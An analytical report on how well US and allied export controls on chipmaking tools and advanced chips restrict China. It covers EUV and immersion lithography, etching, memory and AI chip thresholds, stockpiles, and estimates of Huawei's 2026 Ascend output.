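The logic, DRAM and NAND definitions are better judged by whether the Chinese fabs that meet them can manage without the foreign tools they can't buy than by whether China lacks the capability. Chinese fabs make chips beyond all three thresholds, but a definition that no Chinese fab met would restrict nobody.

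### The eight cases

The table counts changes to parameters since October 2022. It leaves out changes to license policy and to the list of countries.

| Entry or definition | First adopted | Revisions and their cause | Does the line still work? | Does China lack the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Before 2019, when the Dutch began to block sales to China | None | Yes, no machine is near the limit | Yes, its prototype has made no chips |
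| Immersion DUV machines | October 2023 in practice | One: the old formula missed every immersion machine | Yes for resolution, less well for overlay | Partly: its own machines are on trial, but it owns hundreds of ASML's |
| Deposition and etching tools | October 2022 (deposition), October 2023 (etching) | Two rounds: some items covered old tools, others missed equivalent ones | Better for process steps than for hardware details | Partly, least in etching |
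| Logic | October 2022 | None | Yes, though more ordinary chips now cross it | No, SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips |
| DRAM | October 2022 | Two: new layouts and stacking, then wrong figures | Yes for current chips | No |
| NAND | October 2022 | None | Hardly | No |
| AI chips | October 2022 | One: chips with slower links escaped | Partly, it ignores memory bandwidth | No, but it makes few |
| HBM | December 2024 | None | Yes for loose stacks, no for stacks attached to a processor | Yes, in volume |

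The AI chip entry does worse on the last test than its reputation suggests, because China can already make the kind of chip it describes, though not nearly enough of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000. That is well above 4,800, the level at which BIS restricts sales to China.

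In the table, entries on tools don't consistently outlast entries on chips. The EUV entry has held up best, but BIS has revised the deposition and etching entries more than the one on AI chips. The entry on HBM, a finished product, has held up well so far, though it is only two years old. The table covers only eight cases, so why each entry lasted or needed revision matters more than the count.

### Four reasons to expect tool entries to last

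*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) makes the fullest case for relying on controls on tools. Few companies supply the tools, which are exceptionally hard to copy. McGuire also stresses that the machines depend on their makers for parts and servicing. Finally, a toolmaker can't easily redesign a product to fall just below a threshold, as Nvidia does with its chips.

A government that wants to stop sales of chipmaking tools has few companies to watch. According to McGuire, the five largest toolmakers hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that ASML ships all EUV machines and 90 percent of immersion machines.

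But the makers of advanced chips are just as concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies produce HBM and that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. Nvidia dominates AI chips, yet it still designed the A800. Having few suppliers makes an entry easier to enforce, which helps explain why the HBM entry has stayed valid, but it doesn't keep a threshold at the right level.

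EUV machines are slow to develop. ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion bringing EUV to market, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. The company relies on 5,100 suppliers. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to argue that forecasts of commercial Chinese EUV machines should start from the late 2030s.

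Recent news is consistent with a long wait for Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that a Shanghai startup has shown a prototype light source that is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. If light were the only limit, an exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long as one at 250 watts.

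Forecasts for less advanced machines have gone out of date faster. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that a fab with only Chinese equipment probably couldn't make chips more advanced than 90 nanometers. Eight months later, Shanghai Aishengna was building immersion machines for trials at 28 nanometers. McGuire may still have been right about a whole production line, because the machines were for trials rather than production and a fab needs many other tools. AMEC's progress in etching suggests that a Chinese company can catch up in years rather than decades.

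A threshold also stays valid longer when the technology it covers develops slowly. The best immersion machines have had the same legal resolution since 2007. AI chips have improved much more in less time. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. The limit of 4,800, which BIS set to cover the A100, is 9 percent of that.

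Unlike a chip, which works for years without its maker, a lithography machine needs continuing parts and service. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts, and that some experts think Chinese fabs' machines would be inoperable within a year without those staff. McGuire also doubts that China could keep its immersion machines running without ASML.

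ChinaTalk itself gives a less certain assessment. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese, and local fabs could hire them if ASML left. Replacing parts would be harder. The light-source lasers come mainly from Gigaphoton in Japan and Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply replacements, but nobody has tested this across a large fleet.

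American toolmakers stopped servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, but SMIC and YMTC have kept operating and expanding. They may have found parts through intermediaries, or replaced American machines with Japanese and Chinese ones. Either way, losing the makers' support hasn't shut down their etching and deposition lines. Lithography may be different, but the Dutch government still lets ASML service most of its machines in China, so a full cutoff of lithography servicing hasn't been tested.

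The resolution test is harder to design around than the limits on chips. Nvidia needed about a month to offer a slower version of the A100 that fell outside the controls. An ASML immersion machine that fell outside the resolution test would be only slightly better than a dry one, and few fabs would pay for that.

This advantage comes from a gap between two kinds of product, and other tools don't always have such a gap. An etching tool with 19 temperature zones, for example, differs very little from one with 20. Some chip entries do have a gap, such as the one for HBM. Its limit is well above fast graphics memory and below even early HBM, so a memory maker can't get under it by selling a slightly weaker version of its HBM.

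A threshold seems to last when there is a wide technical gap between the products on either side of it, and an entry restricts China for as long as China can't replace the product. EUV machines meet both conditions, and so far HBM does too. Etching tools are often close to a limit, and China increasingly makes its own.

### When the fab does the redesigning

Even when a toolmaker can't redesign its machine, the customer can change its manufacturing process, as SMIC did when it used multiple patterning to make 7-nanometer chips. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a 7-nanometer wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, of which about a dozen need two to four exposures on an immersion machine. They think a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer in total as TSMC does with EUV, which is feasible if the fab has enough machines.

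Huawei now plans to raise transistor density without finer patterns by bonding two layers of logic on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI reports that the first phone chip to use it will have 238 million transistors per square millimeter of footprint, up from 155 million in 2025. The export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding and aligning the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

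AI chips are harder to stack than phone chips because they run hotter and their larger dies are more likely to have defects. Both dies in a stack have to work. Suppose 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone dies are good. About half of all pairs would work (0.7 × 0.7). At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work, and less than 2 percent of pairs. Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in an AI chip until 2030. If it succeeds, the EUV entry could matter less even if it passes all three tests of validity.

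Better software also lets AI companies get more out of the chips they have. Gupta, Walker and Reddie showed in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, then one of the best openly available models, on H20 chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China. They concluded that such software lets companies sidestep limits on measures such as TPP. Their finding is a fair criticism of the idea that chips below the limit are harmless. But the same software makes Huawei's chips more useful, so it also weakens controls on chipmaking tools. It helps American companies too, and they have far more chips to run it on.

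Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that, under international agreements to limit AI, controls on fabs will weaken if dangerous systems come to need less computing power, since a smaller and simpler fab will be enough to supply it. They don't consider this pressing, because a secret fab can't yet make leading AI chips.

### Stockpiles and delay

According to McGuire, Chinese fabs bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022 and about 90 in 2024, which was 70 percent of ASML's worldwide sales of that type. Fedasiuk and Torres blame the increase on the delay before the Netherlands extended its controls, which gave Chinese companies about two years to stock up.

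Those machines can make far more AI chips than China currently produces. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two logic dies of roughly 400 square millimeters. A wafer has room for about 140 such dies. If 40 percent of them work, SMIC needs around 38,000 wafers. At 50 immersion exposures per wafer and 3,000 exposures per machine per day, fewer than two machines could process those wafers in a year. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, about 20 of the roughly 350 machines in China would be enough.

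According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, just before BIS restricted it. Each stack can be used in only one processor, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. An immersion machine can keep making chips for decades if its owner can maintain it. Stockpiling machines can therefore weaken an entry for much longer than stockpiling memory, which delays an entry's effect by a year or two.

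Controls on tools also take time to affect chip supply. Suppose SMIC received an immersion machine in the fall of 2024 and spent six months installing and testing it. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. The machine's first AI chips would then appear around the end of 2025.

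The Netherlands began to require licenses for the NXT:1980i in September 2024, which could hardly have reduced China's output of AI chips before 2026. By contrast, Nvidia had to stop selling the H20 as soon as the US government's letter took effect. Tool entries are hard to judge by recent news because Chinese fabs are still making chips on machines they bought under earlier rules.

### Whether the controls create Chinese competitors

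Critics such as Reinsch argue that restrictions create rivals that eventually make the restrictions pointless, and Foreign Policy In Focus made the same argument in a July 2026 commentary. Reinsch adds that US toolmakers lose revenue they would have spent on research.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that China was funding its own toolmakers long before the controls. AMEC received money from the state chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The paper also says that China has made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls. This is weaker evidence that the controls work than it seems, because governments tend to control the tools that are hardest to make, and progress on those would likely be slower even if the controls had no effect.

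Chinese toolmakers already had state funding before the export controls, but customers showed little interest in their more advanced equipment, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The controls then pushed governments and companies to build a supply chain of their own, which gave the toolmakers customers for that equipment.

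How much this helps depends on the tool, because a willing customer can help fix a machine's software but can't polish the mirrors for an EUV machine. IAPS thinks China has matched foreign capabilities only in simpler work such as packaging and testing. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, and AMEC's deep-hole etching supports that view for at least some steps. Both agree that Chinese lithography is far behind.

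### How many AI chips China makes

The best combined test of these entries is how much AI computing power China can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million such chips in 2026. The estimate starts from how much memory Huawei can get.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably made in China | 750,000 |
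| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together, these Huawei chips have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, which equals about 23 million H100s. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and no substitutes, its output would be about half a percent of Nvidia's this year and 1 percent in 2028.

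Other estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. IAPS, which leaves out chips built from foreign parts, puts China's domestic production at 1 to 2 percent of what US companies make. Epoch AI counts 800,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, four times the maximum that BIS's Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress, probably in large part because its count includes chips with TSMC dies. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, July 2026) warned that Huawei was about to produce millions of AI chips. That is close to Epoch AI's count, but Huawei's Ascend 950 does only half as much computing as an H100.

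Memory is now the tightest limit, as *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) had already concluded. Huawei has responded by designing half of its 2026 chips to work without HBM. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the prompt. This stage takes a lot of computing but relatively little memory traffic.

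CXMT is China's main hope for more HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that it used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. They estimate its overall yield at about 25 percent, which agrees with the news reports. They call stacking the main obstacle, but their figures also attribute more of the loss to making the dies than to stacking them.

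CXMT's low HBM output has commercial as well as technical causes. Ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and, during the current shortage, higher profits. Its plans for the money from its stock market listing don't mention HBM. The Chinese government could push CXMT to make more HBM, and Wang and colleagues assume that it will. The apparent success of the HBM entry is therefore partly due to the memory market.

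Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. The 240,000 chips would need 960,000 stacks, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. But removing those chips would reduce Huawei's share of Nvidia's output only from 3.8 to 3.3 percent. The estimate of smuggled memory is even less certain, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls it highly speculative.

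By 2028, the main limit on Huawei's AI computing should shift from HBM supply to processor quality. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much HBM and its chips would do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. CXMT's growth would by then have weakened the HBM entry considerably. SMIC's best process in mass production has 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use, and SMIC will struggle to catch up without EUV.

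### Why controls on tools and chips need each other

Controls on tools can't limit China's computing power if China can import the chips. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the 100,000 H200s that each of the first Chinese buyers could reportedly purchase would provide about 11 percent as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Nine such licenses would slightly exceed that output. Most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China, but Chinese companies can still train models on them there. A change in license policy can therefore outweigh years of restrictions on lithography, even if the entries on tools stay the same.

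Controls on chips have the opposite weakness, because they don't restrict the chips China makes itself. McGuire argues that the United States can restrict exports of AI chips only as long as China can't produce them. If SMIC and CXMT could supply as many good chips as Chinese companies wanted, a limit on TPP would reduce Nvidia's sales and barely affect China.

Huawei's 910C shows how a gap in one control can undo another. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the chip that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, so SMIC's lack of EUV machines didn't affect those dies. The memory had reached China either before BIS restricted it or through smugglers.

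The two kinds of control can also work against each other. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they buy Huawei's, which gives SMIC and CXMT more money and more reason to improve. Selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies might slow that improvement, but China's government limited purchases of the H200 even after the United States allowed them. Beijing seems willing to give up some computing power now to keep customers for its own chipmakers.
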